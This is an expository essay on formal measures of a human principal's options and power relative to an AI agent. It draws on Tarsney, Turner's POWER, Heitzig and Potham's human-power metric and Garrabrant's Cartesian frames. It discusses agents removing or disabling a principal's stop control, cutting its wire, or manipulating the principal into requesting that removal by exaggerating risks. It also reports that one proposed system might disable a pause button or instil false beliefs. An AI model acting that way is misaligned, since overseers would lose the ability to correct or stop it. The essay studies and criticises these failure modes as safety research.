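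| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after the same kind of relabelling | More often than the other |

Inclusion does not guarantee that the agent chooses the more powerful subtree, because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries, in which case it is indifferent and picks at random. Interiority does guarantee this, because whichever lottery is best in the less powerful subtree, the other subtree offers one that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. But interiority is a very demanding condition. In the running example, the principal cannot change the probabilities of the three cases, so no option set extends in every direction and interiority ranks none of the sets.

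Free information can never hurt an agent of this kind. The agent can always act as if it hadn't learned anything, so the set of lotteries available with the information includes every lottery available without it.

Permuted inclusion compares how much a party can influence outcomes, regardless of which outcomes they are. Tarsney uses an example to show that more power in this sense need not be more attractive. One branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first branch's lottery into one of the two on the second branch, so the second branch gives more power. But any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the first branch, and that preference is exactly as likely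 as the opposite one.

### Why no complete ranking works

All four definitions leave some pairs of subtrees unranked. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable, since no ranking of all decision trees can be a convergent instrumental goal, even in the weak sense. His proof uses two kinds of power that suit different agents, and works as follows with three outcomes.

In the first subtree, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and then faces equal chances of the other two. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If the agent rates two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, it can guarantee a value of 1 in the first subtree by eliminating the bad outcome, while its expected value in the second is at most 4/5. If it instead rates one outcome at 1 and the other two at 0, eliminating a bad outcome gives it an expected value of 1/2, while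 raising the probability of the good one gives it 3/5.

Which subtree a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's three conditions don't settle this. The first subtree is more likely if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the second if nearly all are hard to please, so neither ranking holds in both cases, and calling the two equal is wrong in both. A numerical measure of lost options scores every position and so ranks every pair, which means it has to assume more about the principal's aims than these conditions do.

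The problem matters much less for near-absolute power. Someone with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for them, whatever their utility function. Because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, being able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is almost as good. An arrangement that lets a principal achieve almost anything is therefore close to the best possible for it, whatever its aims. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people are far from being able to get whatever they want, and pursuing power means giving up other things, such as a quiet life. This does not settle whether artificial agents would in fact seek power.

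One person's absolute power does not necessarily reduce anyone else's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to go along with any toppings another suggests. Each friend could get any pizza they asked for, so they all have absolute power over the order. Their power conflicts only if they want different pizzas and are unwilling to defer.

### When having more options is worse

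Kreps's axiom fails for people who expect to choose badly, as Ulysses did. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in 1956. He considered people whose later preferences conflict with their earlier ones, and who may therefore want to restrict their later choices. In such a model, an extra option is harmful only if the later self would take it.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self‐Control*, allow an option to do harm even if the person resists it. They say that someone has a *preference for commitment* if she strictly prefers a subset to the whole set. In their model, the value of a set is

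V(A) = max of [u(x) + v(x)] over x in A − max of v(y) over y in A

where u measures how good an option seems in advance and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose a principal thinks it best to wait for a safety review before running a plan. Waiting has u = 6 and v = 0, while running the plan now has u = 2 and v = 3. If waiting is the only option, it is worth 6. If both options are available, the principal still waits, since 6 is more than 2 + 3, but resisting the temptation costs 3 and the set is worth only 3. If the temptation rises to 5, the principal gives in and gets 2. According to Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, the model can produce all the behaviour that models of conflicting selves produce in finite settings, but it also allows for self-control.

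Their theory relies on an axiom called *set betweenness*, under which two sets combined are never better than the better set or worse than the worse one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that this is too narrow an account of temptation. For example, the axiom implies that facing two temptations is never worse than facing only the more harmful one, but someone who doesn't know which temptation will prove too strong could reasonably prefer to face only one. Set betweenness also rules out the principal in the running example, who values {Go, Redirect} and {Go, Stop} combined more than either set alone.

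A real principal may both learn useful facts and face temptation, so a model of the principal needs to allow for both. The 2001 framework of Dekel and colleagues does this by letting some possible future tastes count in favour of a larger set of options and others count against it. Tarsney avoids the issue by assuming that agents are certain their utilities will never change.

Strategic commitment raises a different problem, because removing an option can change what other people do. Thomas Schelling made this idea central to the study of bargaining, where someone who visibly cannot back down may get better terms than someone who can. In the running example, suppose Redirect has already been removed, leaving Go and Stop, with an expected utility of 6. A rival threatens to reduce the principal's utility by 15 if the plan runs, and is sure to carry out any threat it makes. The principal then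 prefers to stop even in case 1, since 10 − 15 is less than 0, so it gets 0 in every case. If it had publicly destroyed the stop control beforehand, the rival would have had no reason to make the threat, and the plan would have run in every case for an expected utility of 2. Removing Stop therefore lowers the principal's expected utility by 4 if there is no rival and raises it by 2 if there is one.

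This is consistent with the claim that a larger set is never worse when everything else stays the same, but it shows that an agent cannot rely on that claim when other people are watching. Basteck and Lojkine's lemma has the same limit, because it compares menus while holding the other participants' reports fixed. If the principal destroyed the stop control secretly, the rival would still make the threat, and the principal would lose an option and gain nothing.

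Choosing can also take effort, because people have to work out what they want. Ergin and Sarver model this as costly contemplation. The effort alone does not make a larger set worse if people are free to ignore the additional options. An extra option does harm only if ignoring it also has a downside, for example because people might be blamed for ignoring it.

In *Scrutiny and Conservatism*, Cheung and Wang (2026) consider people who know that others will judge their choices with hindsight. In their example, a physician can choose between two ordinary treatments and might also make an experimental one available. She chooses using an imperfect diagnostic report. Adding the experimental treatment raises the average result from 6 to 6.5, but it also raises the standard for judging her, because once she knows the patient's condition, a treatment she rejected may turn out to have been the best.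 The average gap between her result and the best possible one grows from 2 to 3.5. If K measures how much she minds each unit of this gap, the menu is worth 6 − 2K to her without the experimental treatment and 6.5 − 3.5K with it, so she prefers to leave the experimental treatment out if K is above 1/3. From any given menu, she still chooses the treatment that is best for the patient given what she knows.

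The same formula gives a worrying result in the running example. Suppose the principal has to choose before learning the case. It picks Redirect, worth 2.6, whether or not Stop is available. With hindsight it could have got 7.8 from the full set, a gap of 5.2, or 7.4 without Stop, a gap of 4.8. A principal that minds blame at all would prefer to have no stop control, because it does not know when to use one and will be criticized for failing to. Removing the control protects the principal from criticism but does not make the plan less harmful. If the principal is an official acting for the public, its wish to avoid criticism is not a good reason to remove the control.

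### Locking a door at the principal's request

Suppose a woman who is trying to drink less asks her household robot to lock the wine cellar until morning. At midnight she wants a bottle but can't open the door. The robot has removed an option she would have had if it had done nothing, but it seems odd to object, since she asked it to lock the cellar.

The most convincing defence of the robot is that the locked door was one of her options. Earlier in the evening, she could choose between a night with access to the cellar and a night without it. If the robot had refused to lock the door, she would have had only the first. She strictly preferred the smaller set, which fits Gul and Pesendorfer's definition of a preference for commitment. Her request matters because if the robot had locked the door on its own initiative, predicting that she would drink too much, it would have taken that choice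 away from her, even if its prediction was correct.

The reason for letting later orders prevail was that mistakes should be correctable within a reasonable time. A lock that opens in the morning satisfies this, though a permanent one would not. So the robot can keep the door locked overnight, even though the woman at midnight never agreed to this and her order is the latest. But if a pipe bursts in the cellar, the robot should open the door so she can reach the water valve, because she asked it only to keep her from the wine.

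A request from the principal to lock away the stop control itself is harder to judge. The principal could have a good reason. Suppose it expects to panic with probability q and press Stop whichever case holds, but would choose well if there were no stop control to press. Its expected utility is 7.8 × (1 − q) with all three options and 7.4 without Stop, so locking Stop away is better if q is more than about 5%. If Redirect does not work, its expected utility is 6 × (1 − q) with Stop and 2 without it, so locking Stop away is better only if q is more than two thirds. A request that is sensible while Redirect works can therefore become a serious mistake if Redirect fails, and by then the principal can no longer stop the plan.

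The agent may also have influenced the request. If it exaggerated the risk of panic or the reliability of Redirect, the principal's consent does not excuse the removal, because the principal agreed to it on false information. An agent that would benefit from the loss of the stop control has a reason to encourage such a request. Delaying Stop would be safer than removing it. If Stop took effect two hours after the principal pressed it, and the principal could cancel in the meantime, a brief panic would do little damage. In case 3, the harm might happen within those two hours, but the principal could still stop the plan if it had been wrong about Redirect.

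## Putting a number on lost options

Suppose keeping the stop control powered lowers the principal's utility by 1. The inclusion order ranks the set with Stop above the set without it, but it gives no way to weigh the difference against that loss. In the running example, Stop is worth only 0.4 while Redirect works, so the principal shouldn't keep it powered, but if Redirect has failed, Stop is worth 4 and the principal should keep it powered. An agent that faces such trade-offs without knowing the principal's aims needs a number for each option set, and each way of calculating one assumes something different about those aims.

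### Counting options

The simplest number is the number of options in the set. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived it from three axioms:

1. Any two sets with a single option are equally good, since neither offers a choice.
2. Two different options are better than one of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

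Counting options is the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms. In the running example, the first axiom makes {Redirect} and {Stop} equal. The third keeps them equal when we add Go to both, so {Go, Redirect} ties with {Go, Stop}, although the principal values them at 7.4 and 6. The inclusion order leaves nine pairs of sets unranked. Under counting, six of these pairs are tied, and in the other three the set with two options ranks above the set with one.

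The first axiom is plausible for measuring freedom, because someone with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is. It is much less plausible for measuring how well off the principal is, since having only Go is worth 2 and having only Stop is worth 0.

The third axiom is a problem when options are similar. Suppose the agent removes Redirect and installs two more stop buttons in different colours. The principal now has four options instead of three, but its expected utility has fallen from 7.8 to 6. We could group similar options and count the groups, but someone would have to decide which differences matter to the principal, and counting was appealing because it avoided that decision.

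Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, also arrived at counting, by looking for the complete ranking closest to the inclusion order. They measured closeness by the choices the two rankings lead to. For every possible collection of option sets, they compared the sets that are unbeaten under one ranking with those that are unbeaten under the other, and added up the differences. Counting is the only complete ranking with the smallest total. With only two options, x and y, counting has a total of zero, while a ranking that puts {x} strictly above {y} has a total of 2.

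The result depends on that way of measuring closeness. The standard alternative counts the pairs on which two rankings disagree. With two options, it selects the two rankings that break the tie between {x} and {y} and rejects ranking by the number of options. Nishimura and Ok also say that their result is no argument for ranking by number in practice when there are reasons to treat some options as more important than others, as there surely are with a stop control.

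### Inferring future tastes from choices between sets

Kreps's formula, which adds up the value of the best option for each possible future taste, gives no credit for duplicates. The expected utilities in the running example already have this form, with the three cases in the role of future tastes. Multiplying each utility by the probability of its case gives these weighted values:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
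|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 6 | −3 | −1 |
| Redirect | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value of a set is the sum of the highest entry in each of the three columns, using only the rows in the set. For {Go, Redirect}, that is 6 + 1.8 − 0.4 = 7.4.

An agent that watched the principal choose between option sets could at best recover this table, not the probabilities. A principal that thought the three cases equally likely, but whose utilities were 1.8 times as large in case 1, 0.9 times in case 2 and 0.3 times in case 3, would have the same weighted values and make the same choices. So the agent can't tell a principal that thinks case 3 unlikely from one that thinks it likely but doesn't much mind the harm. The difference matters if the agent discovers that case 3 is more likely than anyone thought, because the first principal would then want Stop far more than before.

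The tastes can also be ambiguous. Suppose one person is certain that she will value a at 2, b at 1 and c at 0. Another person has two possible tastes, and the formula adds the weighted values from both. Under the first taste, a has a weighted value of 1, and b and c have 0. Under the second, a and b each have 1, and c has 0. Both people assign 2 to every set that contains a, 1 to every set that contains b but not a, and 0 to {c}, so no choice between these sets reveals whether a person is uncertain.

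Lotteries can separate the two. For example, each person could be offered a set that contains b and a fifty-fifty chance of a or c. The first person values both options at 1, so the set is worth 1. The second would choose the lottery under her first taste, where it is worth 0.5, and b under her second, where it is worth 1, so the set is worth 1.5 to her. Dekel and colleagues could identify the list of tastes almost uniquely because they worked with sets of lotteries. Their method doesn't identify the probabilities, since a larger utility scale for one taste has the same effect as a higher probability of that taste.

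Kreps's formula therefore requires either a record of the principal's choices between sets or an assumption about its possible tastes. A record may not cover a new stop control, because the principal may never have had to choose whether to have one.

### Irreversible choices and the value of learning

Environmental economists met a similar problem in decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace an uncertain future benefit with its average will be too quick to do things they can't undo. Their calculation leaves out what Arrow and Fisher called *quasi-option value*, the extra value of keeping an option open that comes from the chance to learn before deciding.

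Suppose the agent can start the plan now or wait one period, and nobody can stop or redirect the plan after it starts. Running it in the second period yields 10 in case 1 and −10 in the other two, as before, for an average of 2. Starting now also brings a known gain or loss in the first period. If the agent waits, the principal chooses between Go and Stop in the second period, with or without knowing which case holds.

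| First-period effect of starting now | Start now | Wait and learn nothing | Wait and learn the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Loss of 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The quasi-option value is 6 − 2 = 4 in both rows. It is the extra value of choosing the best option in each case rather than the one that is best on average. Comparing the first two columns of results gives the value of delay by itself. In the top row that value is −1, because the principal loses the early gain. In the bottom row it is 1 even if nobody learns anything, for example because a temporary fault would have spoiled the first period.

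An agent that ignored learning would start the plan in the top row, since 3 is more than 2. If it subtracted a penalty of 4 for making the irreversible choice, it would wait. The right penalty depends on how likely the principal is to learn. If the principal learns the case with probability q, waiting is worth 2 + 4q, so the agent should wait if q is above one quarter. If only running the plan could reveal the case, the principal would learn nothing while the agent waited, and a small, reversible trial would be more useful than doing nothing.

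Quasi-option value measures lost options in the same units as the principal's other gains and losses, so an agent can weigh them against each other directly. Calculating it requires the principal's utility function, probabilities for the cases and a forecast of what the principal will learn. An agent that knew all this would have little need for a measure that works when the principal's aims are unknown.

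### Averaging over possible goals

If we know little about someone's goals, we can average over many of them. A party's *attainable utility* for a goal is the most expected utility it could get from its present position if it pursued that goal. Alexander Turner and his co-authors, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define a measure called POWER by averaging attainable utility over a distribution of reward functions in a Markov decision process:

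POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s) is the attainable utility from state s under reward function R, and each step into the future multiplies rewards by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts R(s) because the party had no control over being in its present state. The multiplier in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

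In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If someone can move to any of n final states and stay there, their POWER is the expected maximum of n such numbers, or n/(n + 1). One option gives 1/2, two give 2/3 and three give 3/4.

POWER also depends on how fully a party can use an option. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a state where the party can either stay put or alternate with a second state in which it cannot remain. The first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.58 for a very patient party, which is between the values for one and two full options. Reversible losses reduce POWER only slightly, because if two states can each reach the other with certainty in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ at 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1,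 a lock that the principal can undo in one step lowers the principal's POWER by at most 0.01, while permanently removing one of three options lowers it by about 0.08. The bound doesn't apply if the plan could do irreversible harm while the lock is on.

POWER has the same form as Kreps's formula, since both take the best result for each possible goal and then combine the results. But Kreps inferred the goals from a person's choices, whereas POWER requires the modeller to supply them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that the choice of goals matters, because if the distribution over goals contains only the goal of being in a dead-end state, that dead end has the highest POWER. Similarly, if the modeller assumed that every principal wants to stop, a set with Stop as its only option would score as high as the full set.

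Even if the reward distribution treats all states alike, POWER depends on how the modeller defines those states. Suppose the modeller splits the single state for Stop into "stopped with the lights on" and "stopped with the lights off". If the principal controls the lights, {Go, Stop} now contains three final states and its POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4, while {Go, Redirect} stays at 2/3. If chance determines the lights, the reward for stopping becomes the average of two random numbers, which is less often very high than a single one, and the POWER of {Go, Stop} falls to 31/48, about 0.65. In both cases, the two sets are no longer tied because of a detail that perhaps no principal cares about.

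Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, raised a related problem with Turner about which policies are optimal for most goals. If the final screen in Pac-Man shows the player's score, there are many possible endings, and a very far-sighted agent with a random goal will tend to stay alive to reach more of them. If the screen only ever shows "game over", there is one ending, and Turner agreed that the tendency need not appear. He suggested using slightly less patient agents, so that what happens before the end matters too. That helps with Pac-Man, but it wouldn't help with the lights, where the split concerns the final states themselves.

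A better remedy would be to sample goals that ignore differences nobody cares about. Turner suggested something similar in the same interview, about a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve random goals. When Filan asked whether those goals should concern the positions of individual molecules, Turner thought they should be of the same type as the goals people actually give the agent, which divide the world into objects. I think this is right, but it means a modeller can't compute a meaningful POWER for a principal without knowing something about the principal's aims.

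POWER is also hard to apply to a principal because what the principal can achieve depends on what the agent does next. Turner described work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which one player's gain is another's loss. Two bad chess players could each guarantee a win by playing perfectly against the other's actual moves, so both have the power to win by this measure. As the players improve, their total power falls. A principal could therefore score highly only because the modeller assumes that the agent won't resist.

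A high score also doesn't indicate how an agent will use its power, since both helpful and dangerous agents can have one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 paper on arguments about AI risk, notes that an agent could seek power in this sense out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity.

### Measuring the power of human principals

Some researchers have built a measure specifically for people who deal with an AI system. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define a person's power in a state s as

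W(s) = log₂ of the sum over possible goals g of V(s, g)^ζ

where each goal is a set of states the person might want to bring about. V(s, g) is the probability that she would succeed if she pursued g, taking into account her mistakes, other people's behaviour and the AI system's own policy. The system doesn't try to learn which goal she actually has. Someone who can achieve any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so each doubling of the number of goals adds one bit.

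The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth 0 bits, because each outcome has a probability of ½ and 4 × (½)² = 1. In the running example, a stop control that works 60% of the time adds 0.36 to the sum, so the full set has 1.24 bits instead of 1.58. Removing the control would leave 1 bit. The principal in the example gets no benefit from the unreliable control while Redirect works, but the control still adds 0.24 bits, since some other principal might want to stop in every case.

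The measure can also rise when an agent removes options. It assumes that people make more mistakes when they face more choices, so power is highest at about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six options, and an agent that cut a person's options from twelve to six would raise their power from 0.95 to 1.09 bits. This may well help someone who finds many options confusing, but it contradicts the inclusion order, and the agent has to decide which six options to keep.

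For several people, Heitzig and Potham calculate a reward for each moment as

U = −(sum over people of 2^(−ξW))^η

with ξ = 1 and η = 1.1. The AI system values the future by adding up these rewards with a discount. A larger ξ gives more weight to people with little power, and an η above 1 makes the system avoid periods in which people have much less power than in others. The system takes averages over uncertain future states in the usual way, so its caution about risk comes mainly from ζ. It also doesn't maximise its score fully. It chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best, as a precaution in case the measure has left out something important.

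Setting ξ = 1 prevents any one person's gains from outweighing the loss of another person's last alternative. Suppose two people have two options each, so the sum inside the brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses an option, her term alone becomes 1, and nothing the other gains can make up for it. But the gains of two other people can outweigh the loss. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If one person drops to a single option and the other two go up to five each, the sum is 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. An agent could therefore remove one person's stop control if doing so gave two others enough new options.

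Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive revised versions of these formulas from axioms. For example, under one axiom a goal the person can't achieve must not affect her power, and under another her power over two unrelated situations must be the sum of her power over each. They show that ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1) to protect one person's last alternative against gains to k others, so protecting it against gains to three others requires ξ to be at least 2. The axioms for power over time and under uncertainty also permit formulas that ignore or favour inequality. Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that reduce inequality and uncertainty because they want the system to do so.

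The only experiment in the 2025 paper used a small grid with one simulated human behind a locked door. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is evidence that a system can learn useful behaviour from the measure without being told the human's goal. The experiment doesn't test the treatment of inequality, because there was only one human, and opening the door made every goal on the far side easier to reach. The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests to a companion paper.

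The theoretical analysis gives more reason for concern. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to leave a pause button working in most cases but usually to disable a button that destroys it. If a person can achieve eight goals with the system's help and two without it, destroying the system permanently lowers her power from 3 bits to 1, so disabling the button protects her power by this measure. If the system estimates that its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button as well. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if that made them better at achieving their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they happen only when total human power rises. They are clearly undesirable for a principal who wants to stop a system because it has misjudged what helps people, since the system would use the same mistaken judgement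 to decide whether the button should work.

The measure handles the lights better than POWER does if "stopped" is a single goal that covers both states. Heitzig and Potham reject single-state goals partly because such goals behave badly when a modeller adds detail to the model. But listing the two kinds of stopping as separate goals would still raise the principal's score. The 2026 paper warns that the level of detail and the choice of goals could both lead to convenient but inaccurate models, and calls for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

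### Three measures applied to the running example

The next table compares Kreps's formula, POWER and individual human power. Kreps's formula uses the principal's own utilities and probabilities. POWER is measured when the principal is about to choose, using independent random rewards between 0 and 1. Individual human power is calculated for a principal that makes no mistakes and has three possible goals, one for each option.

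POWER and human power rank the sets exactly as counting does, but unlike the count, they fall more when the second option is removed than when the first is. If the agent removes Stop and then Redirect, POWER falls by 0.08 and then by 0.17, and human power falls by 0.58 bits and then by 1 bit. The principal's expected utility, given by Kreps's formula, falls by 0.4 and then by 5.4. Of the three measures, only expected utility can be compared directly with the 1 unit of utility lost by powering the stop control. For the other two, someone has to decide how much utility a unit of POWER or a bit of human power is worth.

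| Option set | Kreps's formula | POWER | Human power, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Redirect, Stop | 7.8 | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Go, Redirect | 7.4 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Go, Stop | 6 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Redirect, Stop | 3 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Redirect | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Go | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

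## Cartesian frames and choices without a fixed order

A decision tree fixes the order of moves. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agency, proposed a model that starts without a fixed order. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presents the core of this model as a table. The rows are the ways one party can choose to act, the columns are the ways everything else can turn out, and each cell holds the resulting world. Formally, a *Cartesian frame* over a set of worlds W consists of a set of rows A, a set of columns E, and a rule that gives a world a · e for every row a and column e.

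"Everything else" includes other people and machines, so we can describe the same events with a different frame for each party. Garrabrant and colleagues use drivers, snacks and teams as examples. This section interprets their mathematics by applying frames to a principal and an agent.

### A frame for a stop button

Suppose the principal has a stop button, and the agent can cut the button's wire. In the principal's frame, the agent's behaviour belongs in the columns.

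| | Agent leaves the wire alone | Agent cuts the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Principal presses | Stopped | Running |
| Principal doesn't press | Running | Running |

*Cartesian Frames Definitions*, a list of the terms in Garrabrant's original series of posts, treats a property as the set of worlds that have it. A party can *ensure* a property if every world in some row has it. It can *prevent* the property if every world in some row lacks it, and it *controls* the property if it can do both. Here the principal can prevent shutdown by not pressing, but it can't ensure shutdown, because pressing fails in the second column. The principal therefore doesn't control shutdown.

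A party can *observe* a property if, for any two rows a and b, some row gives the same result as a wherever the property holds and the same result as b wherever it doesn't. In the running example, a principal that doesn't know the case has only three rows (Go, Redirect and Stop). None of them redirects the agent in case 2 and lets the plan run otherwise, so the principal can't observe whether case 2 holds. A principal that learns the case has a row for each of its 27 strategies, so it can observe whether case 2 holds.

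Under this definition, a principal left with only Go counts as observing everything, because it has a single row and any plan of the form "do a in case 2 and b otherwise" amounts to that row. Observation in this sense is therefore a poor test of whether an agent has kept its principal informed, since the agent could pass it by removing every option but one.

Garrabrant also proved that no party can both control and observe the same property, provided the table has at least one column. If a party controls shutdown, then in any column one row leads to shutdown and another doesn't. If the party could also observe shutdown, it would have a row that matches the non-shutdown row if the system stops and the shutdown row if it doesn't. In that column the system would stop exactly when it didn't, which is impossible.

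Garrabrant and colleagues treat two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. Adding stop buttons in different colours therefore produces an equivalent frame, unless the worlds record which button the principal pressed.

### Maps between frames

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway and then discovers a third road through the country. The numbers measure how much she likes the result in each kind of weather.

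| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A *map* from frame C to frame D, which they call a morphism, consists of two functions. The function g takes each row of C to a row of D, and h takes each column of D back to a column of C. For every row a of C and every column f of D, they must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

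where · gives the cells of C and ⋆ gives the cells of D. There is a map from the driver's old frame to her new one, which takes each road and each kind of weather to itself. There is no map back, because the country road would have to correspond to an old row containing 6s, and there isn't one.

*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes a map as an interface that lets one party play another's game while still seeing its own. If such a map exists from C to D, the party in D is at least as strong as the party in C. Suppose the party in C can ensure a property by choosing row a. In any column f of D, row g(a) leads to the same world as row a does in column h(f) of C, and that world has the property. The party in D can therefore ensure the property by choosing g(a). The driver could ensure a value of at least 5 before she found the country road, and can now ensure at least 6.

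The two functions run in opposite directions because a party gets stronger by gaining rows or losing columns. If we drop the column in which the agent cuts the wire, there is a map from the principal's old frame to the new one, and the principal can then ensure shutdown.

Many pairs of frames have no map in either direction. If the worlds include which option the principal used, the frames for {Go, Redirect} and {Go, Stop} each contain worlds that the other lacks, so neither maps nor the inclusion order can rank them. Maps are also sensitive to trivial details because they must match worlds exactly. If an engineer replaces the stop control with a more reliable one that beeps, and the worlds include the beep, there is no map from the old frame to the new one. This problem goes away if the worlds leave out the beep.

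### Subagents

Maps can also show that one party is part of another. The party in C is a *subagent* of the party in D if, for every column e of C, there is a map (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e. In every situation the subagent could face, its choice can then be treated as part of the larger party's choice.

*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* distinguishes two kinds of subagent. An *additive* subagent is like the original agent after it has made a commitment, with fewer rows to choose from but the same columns. The driver becomes one if she commits to not taking the country road, and a single map covers all three kinds of weather. A *multiplicative* subagent is like a football player, who decides only part of what the team does.

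The principal and the agent can also form a team. Their joint frame has one column and four rows, one row for each combination of the principal pressing or not and the agent cutting the wire or not. The principal is a multiplicative subagent of this team, and showing this takes two maps. One pairs each of the principal's choices with leaving the wire alone, and the other pairs each choice with cutting it.

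The principal and the agent can ensure shutdown together, if the principal presses the button and the agent leaves the wire alone, but the principal can't ensure it alone. Whether "we" can stop the system therefore depends on whether "we" includes the agent. A modeller who includes it assumes that the agent will cooperate, but a stop button is meant to work without the agent's cooperation.

A subagent can be as powerful as the whole agent it belongs to. In one of Garrabrant's examples, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or let Bob decide. Alice is a subagent of the pair, and the pair is also a subagent of Alice because she can bring about either result without Bob. Similarly, a principal that lets the agent decide whether to stop loses no power over the result if the principal can always make that decision itself.

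### Removal as a commitment the principal never made

*Committing* deletes some rows of a frame, and *assuming* deletes some columns. Garrabrant and colleagues use committing to describe an agent restricting its own choices. But the frame doesn't record who deleted the rows, so the same operation can also represent an agent removing its principal's options.

In the running example, let each world record the case and the option the principal used. If the agent deletes Stop, the eight strategies that never use it remain, and the principal becomes an additive subagent of its former self. The last column of the next table shows the highest utility the principal can guarantee whichever of the three cases occurs.

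| What the principal has | Rows | Expected utility | Utility it can ensure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Redirect, Stop | 27 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Go, Redirect | 8 | 7.4 | −4 |
| Go, Stop | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Go | 1 | 2 | −10 |
| Go, Redirect, Stop, with the case hidden | 3 | 2.6 | 0 |

Removing Stop lowers the principal's expected utility less than removing Redirect does, but it lowers the minimum utility the principal can ensure by more. Hiding which case holds doesn't change this minimum, because the principal can always stop. Losses that don't change the minimum still affect which more specific properties the principal can ensure. For example, without Redirect, the principal can no longer ensure that it gets at least 6 if case 2 holds.

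These frames would look the same if the principal itself had removed Stop. The difference appears only in a larger frame that includes the decision whether to remove Stop. Suppose first that the principal makes this decision. It has 27 strategies with Stop and eight without, but those eight give the same rows as eight of the 27. The principal therefore still has 27 distinct rows and can ensure 0.

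If the agent makes the decision instead, and the principal sees it, the decision belongs in the columns, giving six columns, one for each combination of decision and case. Each row contains a strategy for each decision, so the principal has 27 × 8 = 216 rows. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* calls this combination of two frames a *product*. The principal has eight times as many rows but can ensure only −4, because every row includes the columns in which Stop is gone.

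Once the agent has deleted Stop, we can assume the three columns in which it does so, which means dropping the other columns. Many of the 216 rows differ only in what the principal would have done with Stop available, so they become duplicates, leaving eight distinct rows. These are the rows the principal would have had if it had committed never to use Stop.

### The meteor and the power to interfere

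The agent's ability to delete Stop lowers the utility the principal can ensure from 0 to −4, even before the agent has done anything. Garrabrant illustrates the same effect with someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella after seeing the weather. Her four plans are to carry it always, never, only in rain, or only in sun. He adds a column in which a meteor strikes before she is born. Every plan leads to the same world in that column, so she can no longer ensure that she has an umbrella. She can ensure the weaker property that either she has an umbrella or the meteor strikes, but she can't prevent it, because it holds whenever the meteor strikes. She therefore controls nothing, even in a world where no meteor ever comes. If we assume that no meteor strikes, which removes that column, she controls whether she has an umbrella.

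The same is true of the cut wire. If the table includes a column in which the agent cuts the wire, the principal can't ensure shutdown, even if the agent never touches the wire. Assuming the agent won't cut the wire removes that column, and the principal regains control. But this changes only the table, and the actual wire would still need physical protection, such as a steel pipe.

Philip Pettit and other republican political philosophers hold a similar view of freedom. They consider a slave unfree even if a kind master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. By this standard, a principal whose agent could cut the wire but chooses not to is still subject to the agent's will. The frame supports a similar conclusion, but for a broader reason, since it represents the agent and a meteor in the same way, as columns. The republican objection doesn't cover the meteor because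 it is an objection to being subject to another's will, which a meteor doesn't have.

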